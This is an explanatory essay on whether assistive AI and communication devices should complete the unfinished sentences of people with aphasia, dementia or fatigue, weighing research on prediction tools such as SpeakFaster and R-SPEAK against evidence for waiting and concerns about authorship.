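# When an AI assistant should complete a user's unfinished thought and when it should wait

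## Why people leave thoughts unfinished, and what a listener can do

Aphasia, dementia and severe fatigue all make it hard to finish a sentence. People with these conditions often stop partway, whether or not they know exactly what they wanted to say, and the listener has to decide how to respond. That listener is now often software, such as a voice assistant, a dictation app or a communication device that speaks for its user. Language models can fluently complete almost any fragment, so designers now have to decide whether an assistant should.

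Stopping mid-sentence is normal. Speakers usually plan what they say as they go, according to *You have interrupted me again!* (2024), a paper on making voice assistants usable for people with dementia. Their pauses within sentences last longer on average than the gaps between speakers' turns. Many of these pauses come just before a name, while the speaker searches for it. Illness changes how often people get stuck, how long they stay stuck, and whether they can continue without help.

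### Aphasia

Aphasia is the loss of some ability to produce or understand language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. It does not by itself mean that a person has lost the ability to think. Everyone with aphasia has anomia, which is difficulty retrieving words.

To say a word, a speaker starts from a concept, finds the word that fits it, finds the word's sounds, and then programs the movements of the mouth and throat. Damage at different steps causes different problems. *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* describes how damage to the store of word meanings also impairs the understanding of spoken and written words. Someone who has lost the concept itself has a more severe impairment, which is no longer anomia, and may not recognise the object or know how to use it.

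Casilio, Kasdan and colleagues (2024), in *Four dimensions of naturalistic language production in aphasia after stroke*, looked at how these problems surface in ordinary talk. They rated three minutes of conversation from each of 118 people in the first days after a stroke, and scored four kinds of difficulty:

- **Paraphasia:** the speaker picks the wrong word or the wrong sounds, and often tries to correct them.
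- **Logopenia:** the speaker has too few words, so that speech is slow and effortful and the speaker abandons utterances.
- **Agrammatism:** sentences are short and simple, with grammatical parts missing.
- **Motor speech impairment:** the speaker has trouble programming or carrying out the movements of speech.

One person can have several of these at once. Unfinished sentences are mostly a feature of logopenia, and Casilio and colleagues give two possible explanations: the speaker may have only weak access to the word, or may be suppressing a word that is about to come out wrong. If the second explanation is right, some silences are the speaker holding back an error, and a listener who jumps in interrupts that. The study probably understates how severe these problems can be, because it left out 66 people who did not produce enough usable speech to score, including 12 who made no attempt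 to speak.

How an assistant should respond to an unfinished sentence depends greatly on whether the user has a complete thought behind it. People with aphasia often do. *Timing of implicit processes in aphasia* explains that researchers generally understand anomia as blocked access to words the person still has, partly because the same person's performance can vary so much. Someone who can't find a word in the morning may be able to say it that afternoon.

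Brain imaging also suggests that people can retain concepts despite aphasia. In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) scanned people's brains while they looked at 57 pictures of things like a cheetah, a harp and a truck and silently thought of each thing's features. A program then tried to match the activity patterns for two pictures it had not been fitted to with the correct pictures. It was right 71% of the time for six people with aphasia and 69% of the time for eight people without, compared with 50% for guessing. These groups are tiny, the aphasia was mild to moderate, and the concept of a harp is much simpler than a message to a relative. Still, the result fits the reports of many people with aphasia that they can say a word in their head but not aloud. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of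 people with aphasia*, Alexander, Hedrick and Stark (2024) asked 23 adults at 30 moments over three weeks whether they were experiencing inner speech, and they said yes more than 78% of the time. None of the 23 had severe aphasia, and seven scored too high on the test to be classified as having aphasia, so the figure may not apply to people who can barely speak.

### Dementia

Dementia impairs speech as well as memory, attention and decision-making, and pauses are one of its more measurable effects. *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, collects evidence that pauses grow longer and speech slows in Alzheimer's disease.

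The pauses seem to come largely from working out what to say. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading commands aloud to Amazon's Alexa. The 25 with dementia spoke more slowly than the healthy group, yet silence made up a smaller share of their recordings, probably because the script supplied the words. A voice assistant could therefore do well on scripted commands and still cut people off when they talk freely.

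Dementia can also make people lose the thread of what they were saying. *Going off the rails* distinguishes local coherence, the link between one statement and the next, from global coherence, the link between each statement and the overall topic. A speaker who begins with a holiday, moves on to the drive there and ends up on the price of petrol has kept local coherence but lost global coherence. In a 2023 study of 104 people with dementia, *Spoken discourse in episodic autobiographical and verbal short-term memory*, global coherence accounted for more than half of the variation in how well people remembered events from their own lives, though the link could run in either direction. People who lose the thread do not always pause. *Combining Linguistic, Behavioral and Visuospatial Measures to Characterize Multidomain Impairment in Dementia* found that people with dementia produced more utterances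 than the comparison group, but their utterances were simpler and had less to do with the task.

This makes a broken-off sentence harder to interpret than it is in aphasia. The speaker may have the thought but lack the word, or may have lost the thought too. If the thought is gone, there is no intended ending to recover, and the speaker has nothing to check a plausible suggestion against.

### Fatigue

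In the third condition, the person has the words, but saying each one takes effort. The clearest example is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Between 44% and 86% of people with ALS experience fatigue, according to *Rehabilitation Interventions in Adults with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*. Talking can cause it. In a 2013 interview study, *The patient experience of fatigue in motor neurone disease*, a woman called Carole blamed her tiredness on the effort of breathing, which speaking made worse. *Communication Support for People with ALS* advises speakers to rest often and save their energy for the conversations that matter most.

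Multiple sclerosis also commonly causes fatigue. *A Conceptual Framework for Evaluating Impairments in Myasthenia Gravis* quotes a man with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which muscles weaken with use, on sentences ending this way: "I would start sentences and I couldn't finish them."

A tired speaker may also stop on purpose, having judged that the listener can work out the rest. This is very different from a failed word search, in which the speaker is visibly trying to find a word. A question from the assistant burdens a tired speaker because it calls for more speech. The right amount of help may change over a single day. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) suggest in *It's Complicated* that people with ALS may want little prediction while they are fresh and whole sentences predicted once they tire, though nobody has yet tested their proposals with users.

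The three conditions overlap. A quarter of the people with aphasia whom Casilio and colleagues studied also had dysarthria, which is weakness or poor control of the speech muscles. A diagnosis alone is therefore not enough for an assistant to determine why a person left a particular sentence unfinished.

### Augmentative and alternative communication

People who cannot rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), methods and devices that supplement or replace speech. Nearly all AAC, from cardboard letter boards to apps that speak typed text aloud, is slow.

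*One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (Weinberg, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author has used AAC for 13 years, reports that most AAC users communicate at 12 to 18 words a minute. *'What I Think about When I Type about Talking'* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025) gives lower rates for people who type with one finger or with their eyes, and much lower rates for switch scanning. Switch scanning users step through letters or words on a screen and select one with a switch, which can be a button, a blink or a puff of air. The last column of the table shows how long a twelve-word sentence takes at each rate.

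| Method | Words per minute | Time for twelve words |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 120–185 | 4–6 seconds |
| AAC, most users | 12–18 | 40–60 seconds |
| One-finger typing or eye gaze | 8–10 | 72–90 seconds |
| Switch scanning | about 1.7 | about 7 minutes |

Seven minutes is long enough for any conversation to move on. The delay also affects how others see the user. Weinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which partners judged AAC users less capable or less engaged when the device lagged behind the conversation. This is why designers have spent decades trying to build machines that predict what a user is about to say.

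### Four responses to an unfinished sentence

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A man with aphasia is dictating a text message to his daughter, who has asked him to lunch. He says "Sunday... I don't..." and stops. He means that he doesn't have a lift. He wants to come and hopes she will offer to fetch him, but the assistant has no access to any of this.

It can **wait**, keeping "Sunday... I don't..." on the screen and the microphone on, and sending nothing to the daughter. If he finds "lift" or "car" after ten seconds, the message is entirely his, but he gets no help if the word never comes. Waiting also requires the software to recognise that he hasn't finished, but many voice systems treat a short silence as the end of a turn.

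It can **ask an open question**, such as "What about Sunday?" Another version repeats the start of his sentence for him to finish, as in "You don't... what?" Researchers call this an incremental clarification request, and people often use it with each other. Either question leaves the content to him, but it also asks him for the word he has just failed to find, although he may be able to get around it by saying "no car" or miming a steering wheel.

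The assistant can **offer a guess**, such as "Do you mean you don't want to come on Sunday?" An offered guess is a completion (words that a listener or machine supplies to finish what someone has begun) phrased as a question, and it counts only if the user accepts it. He can answer by shaking his head. *What is Functional Communication?* (Doedens and Meteyard, 2022) describes a similarly easy exchange in a café, where a customer can order by nodding when the barista lists the options. The guess about Sunday is wrong, so the user has to reject it and the assistant has to try again, but his daughter never sees the wrong guess.

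Or it can **complete the sentence silently**, which means speaking, sending or acting on a completion without asking the user. The daughter receives "I don't think I can make it on Sunday." The message is grammatical, polite and believable, but it is nearly the opposite of what her father meant. This is substitution, because the model's guess has replaced his meaning. She has no reason to doubt the message, and he may not notice the error, since aphasia often affects reading as well as speech.

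Human listeners make this mistake too. *An Automated Approach to Examining Conversational Dynamics*, a 2015 study of talk between people with dementia and their carers, includes an exchange in which a carer asks who was best, the person with dementia or another woman. The person answers, "I think I was the strongest." The carer says, "She was strong," and asks whether she won any trophies. Both people were in the room, so the speaker at least had a chance to object.

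### Word, phrase or whole message

Completions also differ in size. Waller and colleagues distinguish between finishing a word the user has started, predicting the next word, and predicting an entire phrase or utterance. In the example, turning "Sun" into "Sunday" adds three letters to a word the man has nearly chosen. Adding "have" after "I don't" commits him to a little more, and writing the whole message means deciding for him whether he is coming to lunch.

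Frisch and colleagues call predictions of several words or whole sentences "big swings". These predictions could save the most time for the slowest users, such as someone who scans with a switch, for whom a whole-sentence guess can save seven minutes. But mistakes also take these users the longest to fix, because every correction takes more selections, so a wrong guess can waste several minutes.

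An assistant can let the user accept only part of a suggested completion. Waller and colleagues built a prototype called GenieTalk that offers sentences the user has typed before and lets the user keep only the first part. Someone who once typed "I went home last night in a taxi" can keep the words up to "night" and write a new ending about the cat bringing in a bird. They observe that with ordinary stored phrases, users must either send text that is merely good enough or start over.

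### Speaking through an assistant and speaking to it

The man in the example is speaking *through* his assistant, which passes his words to someone else. At other times he might speak *to* it, asking it to play music or answer a question. The assistant can respond in the same four ways in both cases, but different people see its errors.

When an assistant completes a spoken request wrongly, the person who made it can usually see the mistake. *You have interrupted me again!* describes a care home resident with multiple sclerosis who used Alexa to turn off the bedroom light without calling a carer, and who called this the first personal autonomy they had regained since the diagnosis. If Alexa had switched off the wrong light, the resident would have known at once and could have tried again. Some mistakes are harder to notice. The recordings that Cohn and colleagues analysed include a command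 for Alexa to remember that a daughter's birthday is June first. If Alexa saved the wrong date, the mistake could go unnoticed until June.

When someone speaks through an assistant, the listener may take the assistant's error for the user's own words. The daughter replies "Never mind, another time", and her father has to work out what went wrong and explain it with the same speech difficulty he had at the start. Frisch and colleagues also warn that conversation partners who know AI is involved may come to believe it is producing the messages, and discount those that really are the user's own.

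## The case for completing the thought

In the Sunday lunch example, the assistant did harm by finishing the father's sentence. People who favour completion accept that this will sometimes happen, but they argue that waiting also does harm, which many of them have experienced. People talk over someone who needs a minute to answer, and that person may get too tired to finish or may finish too late for the remark to matter.

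### What slow speakers lose

Jokes show the harm of delay most plainly, because few are still funny a minute later. For *Why So Serious?* (2025), Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues interviewed seven AAC users about humour, and six said they always feel they are "falling behind" in conversation. The lead author, himself an AAC user, types quickly but still often finds that "the joke window is long gone" when he finishes. One participant described noticing something funny halfway through typing another sentence and having no way to say it without losing that sentence. Another said that "you have to sacrifice what you would want to say" when it is too long.

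That last remark casts doubt on the assumption that users will produce the message they had in mind if they get enough time. Slow speakers already shorten their messages, so a fair test of completion compares the assistant's version with the shortened one the user would have managed alone.

People with aphasia report similar losses. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), a study of what they want from AI tools, one participant found it "very embarrassing to keep people waiting for a long time". Another said that listeners sometimes "just turn around and leave". A third, whose husband gets asked for answers instead, said that other people "just need to wait for me to finish". Someone who hates being talked over may want listeners to be more patient rather than an AI to complete the sentence.

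Completing a thought can also save the user effort. One of the seven people interviewed about humour, who can speak some of the time, said that having AAC meant not having "to worry about rationing speech". Typing can also take so much effort that people ration it. Frisch and colleagues describe Nomon, a system that shows a small rotating clock beside each letter or word. The user presses a switch when the right clock reaches noon, and may have to do this several times before the system can identify one letter. When typing is this slow, some remarks never seem worth making. Waller and colleagues compare such choices to those of a disabled person who wants something from across the room and must first decide whether fetching it is worth the effort.

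### From the next letter to the whole message

Prediction methods differ in how much the user supplies and how much the system fills in. The table uses invented suggestions to show what someone might have to supply with each method to write "I don't have a lift on Sunday".

| Method | The user supplies | The system might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Letter prediction | "I don't have a li" | "f" |
| Word completion | "Sun" | "Sunday" |
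| Next-word prediction | "I don't have a" | "lift", "car", "clue" |
| Stored phrases | A keyword or button | "Can you pick me up?" |
| Initials | "idhalos" | "I don't have a lift on Sunday" |
| Keywords | "no lift Sunday" | "I've no lift on Sunday, could you fetch me?" |
| Conversation only | Nothing | "I'd love to come!" or "Sorry, I can't make it" |

Until recently, most systems relied on n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of which words tend to follow which. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues note in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (2024) that n-gram models typically use no more than the previous four words. A large language model can use hundreds, including what the other person has just said, which makes the last three rows of the table practical.

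Language models can also predict single letters, though less directly, because they process text in chunks called tokens, which are often longer than a letter, and their training text rarely contains half-written words. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, give the example of a user who has typed "yeste". When they had a model predict what came next, it gave the letter "r" a probability of 0.5%. When they removed the unfinished word and had the model generate it from the start, keeping only words that began with "yeste", the probability rose to 99.99%.

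Every letter a user types is evidence of what they mean. The first letters of a seven-word sentence rule out nearly every other sentence in English. Three keywords identify the subject but leave the tone and the request open. If the user types nothing, the model has only the conversation, which shows that the daughter has asked about lunch but not whether the user wants to accept or refuse. Methods that save the user more typing therefore leave more room for error.

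### Keystroke savings

Researchers usually measure the work saved as a keystroke saving rate:

*keystroke saving rate = 1 − (actions taken with prediction ÷ keypresses needed to type every character)*

"I don't have a lift on Sunday" has 29 characters, counting spaces and the apostrophe. Someone who types the initials "idhalos" and selects the right sentence takes eight actions, so the saving is 1 − 8/29, or 72%. If the closest suggestion is instead "I don't have a lesson on Sunday", which has the same initials, the user might click that sentence, click "lesson", pick "lift" from a list of replacements and press the speak button. That makes 11 actions, and the saving falls to 62%. The saving can be negative when corrections take more actions than typing the whole sentence would have.

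SpeakFaster, a system that Cai and colleagues built at Google, offers the user five sentences at a time. If none is close to what the user wants to say, they can spell out one of the words, fully or in part, and the system tries again. In the worst case, the user spells out every word, so they can still write any message.

In a simulation with a user who never made mistakes, SpeakFaster saved 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for word prediction on an ordinary phone keyboard. When the model could see the earlier conversation, it suggested about two-thirds of the intended replies from only the first letter of each word. Without the conversation, that share fell by about half.

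Cai and colleagues then tried the system with two men who had ALS and typed with their eyes. Both had normal cognition but could not speak.

| Participant and task | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man, copying set replies | 4.1 words per minute | 6.5 | +61% |
| First man, composing replies | 4.4 | 6.4 | +46% |
| Second man, composing replies | 8.1 | 10.4 | +29% |

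For the first man, the time to write a ten-word sentence fell from about two and a half minutes to a minute and a half. That is a large gain, but still far too slow for making a joke in conversation. The figures are also uncertain, because his improvement on replies he composed himself could be due to chance, and the second man's comparison is between 27 phrases from test chats and six months of everyday typing. The two men saved 32% to 36% of keystrokes, about half the savings in the simulation, because real people mistype initials and overlook the right answer.

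The initials method also requires the user to know every word of the sentence in advance and be able to spell. This suits people with ALS, but not someone with aphasia who has got as far as "I don't" and cannot find the word "lift".

Other systems take different kinds of input, but the evidence for them is mostly weaker. KWickChat, a 2022 system that preceded SpeakFaster, turned keywords into sentences and cut keystrokes by about 71%, according to Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) in *Your voice is your voice*. Their own system, Speak Ease, accepts speech and text and lets the user set an emotional tone. They evaluated it in a feasibility study and with a focus group of speech therapists, with more interest in expressiveness than speed. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* combines blinking with a language model and reports typing 1.4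 to 2.3 times as fast as three earlier methods. The test had ten participants and covered only four requests, such as "Hot" and "Curtain".

### Reading suggestions also costs time

The main objection to this argument is that keystrokes are only part of the work. The user must also stop, read the suggestions, decide whether any is right and, if none is, return to the sentence. Waller, who uses AAC and has researched it since the 1980s, has often recommended word prediction but does not use it herself. She says that thinking about where a phrase might be stored "actually impedes my interaction".

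Older research on word prediction supports her. Waller and colleagues argue, based partly on simulations Koester and Levine published in 1998, that longer lists of suggestions bring diminishing returns because the extra suggestions are less accurate and the list takes longer to scan. Gaines and Vertanen cite a 2021 study by Kristensson and Müllners in which word prediction could speed up or slow down typing, depending on how and when suggestions appeared and on the user's strategy.

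The SpeakFaster study measured how long users took to choose from suggested sentences. The first participant with ALS took about 13 seconds when he was copying a set reply and 21 seconds when he was composing his own. A single keypress took him 3.5 to 5 seconds. Across the study, choosing a sentence took about as long as three to six keypresses.

Those figures allow a rough calculation of when a suggestion is worth reading. A correct guess at the lift message saves 21 actions. If reading the list takes as long as six keypresses, it saves time overall when the right sentence appears at least about three times in ten. Completing "Sun" as "Sunday" saves only two actions, and touch-screen typists in the same study took as long to choose a single word as to press two or three keys. The calculation leaves out the time needed to fix wrong guesses and the effect of losing one's train of thought,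 but it suggests why word prediction has so often disappointed and why researchers keep returning to whole sentences.

Whether completion saves time also depends on how slowly the person types. Cai and colleagues also tested SpeakFaster with 19 people who do not use AAC, typing on a phone. With it, they were 13% faster when copying replies and 10% slower when composing them, with no reliable difference overall. On average, it saved them 1.4 seconds of typing per word but added 1.7 seconds of reading, waiting and correcting. For the man with ALS, it added 5.2 seconds of this work per word, but he had been spending nearly 15 seconds per word on keypresses, so he still saved considerable time overall.

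SpeakFaster ran on LaMDA, a 64-billion-parameter Google model now several generations old. A current model would probably include the right sentence in its suggestions more often, but users would not read the suggestions any faster, so better models weaken the objection without removing it. Design can also help. GenieTalk, the prototype that Waller has used, places each suggestion next to the letter the user is likely to press next, which reduces eye movement.

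### Does completion reduce fatigue?

Reducing fatigue should be the best argument for completion, since a tired person gains most from every action saved. But there is little direct evidence that completion reduces fatigue. Cai and colleagues measured actions and seconds, not tiredness. People who type with their eyes also use them to read suggestions, so replacing twenty keypresses with 13 seconds of reading may rest their eyes less than the number of keypresses saved would suggest.

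To test their idea that tired users will accept bigger predictions, Frisch and colleagues recommend combining counts of physical actions with questionnaires about workload and possibly eye tracking or brain recordings. Because correcting wrong guesses also takes effort, they propose that the system should detect when someone is making many corrections and rely less on the language model. A system that responded only to tiredness, by making longer guesses, could tire the user further with corrections.

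The available evidence is the opinion of users. In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) asked 12 AAC users to try a language model for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. Participants thought the suggestions could save them time as well as physical and mental effort. They were less sure about the style, and wanted the phrases to sound like them.

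In one example from the study, a partner asks "Hey, how is it going?", the user types "OK", and the system offers four replies, including "I'm doing well, thanks", which is more cheerful than "OK". Participants usually found the suggestions very useful, especially for requests, but occasionally none of the four matched what they meant. The study used models from 2023, and participants were judging what the tool might save them, not how they felt after a day of using it.

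### Giving up control for timing

Some users will accept a looser fit if the words arrive on time. After their interviews, Weinberg and colleagues built four interfaces that listen to a conversation and suggest jokes, using the language models of the time:

- **Context Bubble Selection:** the user picks lines from a live transcript, and the system suggests jokes about them.
- **Keywords:** the user picks from six words drawn from the last few sentences.
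- **Wizard:** the user picks keywords and then associations for them, and clicking a suggestion speaks it at once.
- **Full-auto:** the system shows what it rates the best joke, and the user can play it, edit it or ask for another.

Five AAC users tried the interfaces in staged conversations with a researcher, though one had to leave before reaching Full-auto. Context Bubble Selection scored best for matching what people wanted to say. Full-auto gave users the least control, but three of the four who tried it rated it effective and the other was neutral. One called it "the best of the interfaces so far due to simplicity". Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users will give up some control when timing is critical, whereas earlier studies without time pressure had found them reluctant to do so.

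The recordings cast some doubt on that conclusion. One of the four ignored Full-auto's suggestions and typed everything himself, perhaps because his on-screen keyboard covered them. Another asked for a new joke at least 24 times, edited and used three, and otherwise wrote their own. In the clearest case of someone handing over control, the researcher asked a woman about pineapple on pizza, and she let the system supply her opinion, which was that it was "like a funky dance party in your mouth". In the interviews, four of the seven had also put expressiveness ahead of timing.

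Getting a joke about pizza wrong also matters little. The same person might happily let a model supply the joke but object strongly if it answered an invitation from her daughter. The study supports heavy completion where delay would ruin the remark and a mistake would do little harm, which describes a good deal of small talk.

Lingraphica, an American company that makes communication devices, now sells a tool close to Full-auto. Its Conversations app transcribes what the other person says and drafts several replies, which the user can steer with keywords or an intention such as agreeing. According to Lingraphica's *Leveraging AI in AAC to Improve Conversations* (2026), people took an average of 15 seconds to complete a test conversation with the app, compared with 1 minute 14 seconds with the company's older tools. Everyone finished with the app, compared with 56% with the older tools. The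 company tested 13 people, selected for good comprehension, thinking and reading. The 56% can't be a share of 13 people, so it must rest on some other count. More importantly, the company doesn't report whether the replies were what the users would have said.

Some people have chosen this kind of help for daily life. In *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*, published by the British AAC charity Communication Matters, a user explains why they opted in to AI-generated prompts and an AI voice. The writer knows that others will ask "whose words are these really", an objection that supports waiting, and wants that debate to continue. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a longer first-person account of a model personalised to its user. These writers have weighed the trade-off for themselves, but they are articulate people who can explain a preference and switch the feature off.

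### What people with aphasia hoped for

Completing a thought is harder when the user has aphasia, because they may be unable to supply either the words or the initials. R-SPEAK, a British prototype, transcribes whatever the user manages to say and passes the text to a language model along with the conversation partner's question. The model fills in missing words and removes hesitations, and the user then checks or edits the sentence before the phone speaks it.

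*Development and Qualitative Evaluation of R-Speak* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 test of the R-Speak prototype with four stroke survivors, three with moderate aphasia and one with mild. Each answered eight prepared questions about booking a holiday. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave the prototype an average of 75 out of 100, with individual scores from 62.5 to 85. Scores above 70 count as acceptable.

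They also had high hopes for it. One called it "marvellous". The wife of another said that he wanted to order a meal or go up to the bar without her, and that at 62 he should be able to. That benefit is independence, which is separate from speed. She often speaks for him now, so his choice is between her completing his thoughts and the phone doing it, and he can take the phone into a pub on his own.

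Six clinicians who saw a demonstration were more cautious. One did not want to give people "false hope", because conversation involves much more than language. Others thought the system might become another useful tool, perhaps for patients on a ward at the weekend, when no speech therapist is there to interpret.

The clinicians' caution seems justified, because the four users came from the group that had advised on the design, and researchers helped them through the session. A usability score measures whether an app is easy to operate, but both groups also found R-SPEAK slow and sometimes inaccurate. The delay, at least, looks fixable. Al-Tamimi and colleagues later found a much smaller model that answered in 0.6 seconds instead of 2.4, and an AI judge scored it only slightly lower.

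Checking the output is a harder problem. One of the four users said that "some people can't read" the text on the screen. A clinician added that users must be able to tell whether a sentence is right, and asked whether they could manage this. Participants suggested reading the sentences aloud or offering two to choose from, which would make the check easier.

SpeakFaster, R-SPEAK and all four joke interfaces leave the final selection to the user, so their results support only completions that someone has chosen. Letting the assistant speak without this check is the fastest way to remove the burden of choosing. People who find choosing hardest have the most to gain from that, but they are also the least likely to notice when the assistant has said the wrong thing.

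## The case for waiting

If the assistant had waited in the Sunday lunch example, the daughter would not have received a refusal that her father never meant. But waiting takes users time and effort, so its supporters have to explain how users benefit.

People who favor waiting make three arguments. People can often finish their own sentences if they get enough time. The words someone sends should be their own. And searching for a word is practice, which may make it easier to find next time. These arguments apply to different people. A man with ALS who types with his eyes already knows every word he wants, so he gains no practice from spelling them out, but he may care very much about sounding like himself.

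### What people say when the listener waits

Most people try to avoid silences and keep a conversation moving. Conversation researchers call this forward movement *progressivity*. Leaman and Archer argue in *Benefits of time for self-repair in aphasia* (2022) that conversation therapy for aphasia usually favours progressivity too, by teaching partners supportive techniques that keep the talk going. The person with aphasia then gets fewer chances to sort out a sentence alone.

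Leaman and Archer studied conversations in which the listener waits. Ten people with mild or moderate aphasia each talked with two partners, who stayed attentive and gave them time when they got stuck. The partners did not guess the missing word or suggest ways around it, according to *Linguistic Analysis of Effortful Utterances in Spontaneous Conversations* (Leaman and Archer, 2021), an earlier two-page account of the same work. The researchers took samples of 8 to 12 minutes, found every silence or "um" that lasted at least two seconds, and looked at what the person managed to say in that turn.

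The earlier account covers 313 of these effortful utterances and reports that 95.5% were meaningful. The breakdown shows that this figure depends on a generous definition of "meaningful".

| What the person produced | Share of utterances |
|---|---|
| Content clear enough to classify | about 76% |
| Some informative words, but too short or unclear to classify | 8.3% |
| A remark about the difficulty, such as "I know the word" | 10.9% |
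| Nothing informative | 4.5% |

"I know the word" is useful to a listener because it signals that the speaker is still searching and may want more time. But if the father had said it, his daughter would still not know whether he was coming to lunch. The 2022 article has a more sensible figure, which is that people contributed meaningful personal information in about 80% of 311 turns. Half of those contributions introduced something new, and the other half added to the current topic.

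The average turn contained only 3.72 words, but a few words can change what a speaker appears to mean. Adding "have a lift" to "I don't" changes an apparent refusal into a practical problem that the daughter can solve. The largest share of the utterances, 41.5%, contained facts about the speaker's own life. A language model has little basis for guessing these, especially when the speaker introduces a subject that nothing earlier in the conversation points to.

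People with mild or moderate aphasia often have something to add after a long pause, and a listener who jumps in after two seconds may well lose it. It's harder to say how much the waiting itself helped, because there was no comparison group whose partners guessed or completed sentences. Some of these people might have said just as much, or more, with help. Nobody in the study had severe aphasia. Leaman and Archer also judged whether each utterance was meaningful, not whether it was what the speaker had set out to say. Saying "the leg man" after giving up on "physiotherapist" contributes to the conversation, but saying "it was nice" after giving up on a whole story may do so too.

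The partners were also unusually good at waiting. Most were speech-language pathologists, who have practice at looking interested through a long silence. The title of the 2022 article begins "If you just stay with me and wait", and staying with the speaker may matter as much as waiting. An assistant that shows a blank screen for twenty seconds gives no sign that it is still listening. Keeping the man's words visible with a clear "still listening" signal would be closer to what these partners did, although the study doesn't show whether people would respond to a signal as they do to a face.

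Time may also help someone who hasn't yet decided what to say. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, write that children learning to use AAC need "micro" time to produce a message they already have in mind and "macro" time, with more experiences and opportunities, to work out what they think. The distinction comes from work with children, but adults also start sentences before they know how they will end. The father may still be deciding whether to ask his daughter for a lift or make an excuse, and if the assistant finishes his sentence, it makes that decision for him.

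This argument is weaker for people with dementia. If someone has forgotten what they were saying, more silence may not help them remember and may only make the lapse more obvious. *Keeping the conversation going*, an analysis of couples affected by dementia remembering things together, found that the partners put the flow of talk first. That seems reasonable when they're reminiscing about a holiday, because it hardly matters whether the hotel was in Nice or Cannes, but it would work badly for arranging a hospital appointment, where the details need to be right.

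### Speaking for someone and speaking instead of them

Researchers have studied what happens when people complete sentences for a spouse with aphasia, and Martinelli (2021) reviews the main findings in *Illuminating Collaborative Talk in Healthcare Interactions with People with Aphasia*. In 2004, Croteau and colleagues defined "speaking for" as adding new information when an interviewer has asked the person with aphasia a question. Spouses did this often and for several purposes, from answering the question outright to suggesting what the person might say.

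Three years later, Croteau and colleagues separated speaking for the person with aphasia from spouses' other contributions, such as helping to find a word, checking a guess or encouraging the person to go on. They then looked at who talked over the next nine turns. Spouses spoke for the person in about half of their contributions, and only these were followed by a drop in how much the person took part.

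This suggests that an assistant may intrude much less by helping someone find the word "lift" than by writing the whole reply. But the evidence doesn't show that speaking for a partner caused the drop. A spouse may step in when their partner is tired or has run out of things to say, and would have said less anyway. Croteau and colleagues also noted that spouses often kept the conversation flowing, and that even speaking for a partner could save them from embarrassment.

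A spouse can also say the words while the person with aphasia decides what to communicate. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the *author* of an utterance, who chooses its sentiments and words, from the *animator*, who physically produces it. A newsreader, for example, animates words that someone else wrote. In 2004, Simmons-Mackie and colleagues applied this distinction to aphasia and described a "fine interactive line" between helping someone express an idea and taking over the conversation. If a man points to the fish on a menu and his wife tells the waiter "he'll have the fish", she is the animator, but the choice is his. If she orders the fish without looking at him, she has taken the choice away.

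Speaking for someone can become a problem as an illness progresses. For *The Complexities of Speaking for Another* (2009), Purves interviewed a woman with progressive nonfluent aphasia, a condition that gradually takes away speech, along with her husband and their four adult children. The family also recorded their own conversations over three months. The husband's habit of speaking for his wife grew out of long-standing patterns in how the family talked, but they described it as a problem now that she had aphasia. This was only one family, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who never minded being interrupted before a stroke won't mind it afterwards, when they find it much harder to take the conversation back.

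When an assistant oversteps by speaking for a user, it can be harder to notice than when a husband answers for his wife. Everyone in the room can hear that the husband is speaking, but a communication device speaks a model's sentence in the same voice it uses for its owner's own words.

Griffiths and colleagues show how little of the user an AI-written message may contain. They held a short conversation with ChatGPT about the rain and a planned pub crawl, as if it were replying on behalf of an AAC user who had given no input. The replies were friendly and plausible, but none of the opinions in them came from a user. The researchers then told the model that the user was a woman from Mansfield who liked Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City, and asked for small talk. It produced chatty lines about all of these, which sounded more personal, but the user still hadn't chosen to say any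 of them. In real life, a relative or therapist who fills in such a profile could also get the user's interests wrong.

Griffiths and colleagues compare this use of AI to facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper guides the hand of a person who can't speak. They don't claim that every AAC device with a language model works this way. It depends on whether the user understands the message and has consciously chosen it or helped to build it. On authorship, they distinguish who creates the intent from who generates the words.

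Those questions make the authorship argument more flexible than a rule that people must write every word themselves. If the father types "no lift Sunday" and picks "I've no lift on Sunday, could you fetch me?", most of the words are the model's. The intent is largely his, though he should check that he wants to ask to be fetched. If he types nothing and the device accepts the invitation for him, neither the intent nor the words are his. On this view, waiting is safest because it leaves both the intent and the words to him, but keyword systems can preserve much of what matters.

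Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), who work for the AAC app company AssistiveWare, reach a similar position in *Let's Look Before We Leap*. Zisk also uses AAC. They raise three concerns about authenticity. First, a model produces a statistically likely response, while AAC users often have unusual vocabularies and want to say unlikely things. Second, people already suspect AAC users of not writing their own messages, and AI gives them another reason to do so, even when the user spelled out every letter. Third, people disagree about what authenticity means. Some AAC users, for example, don't want a device voice that sounds like their own speaking voice.

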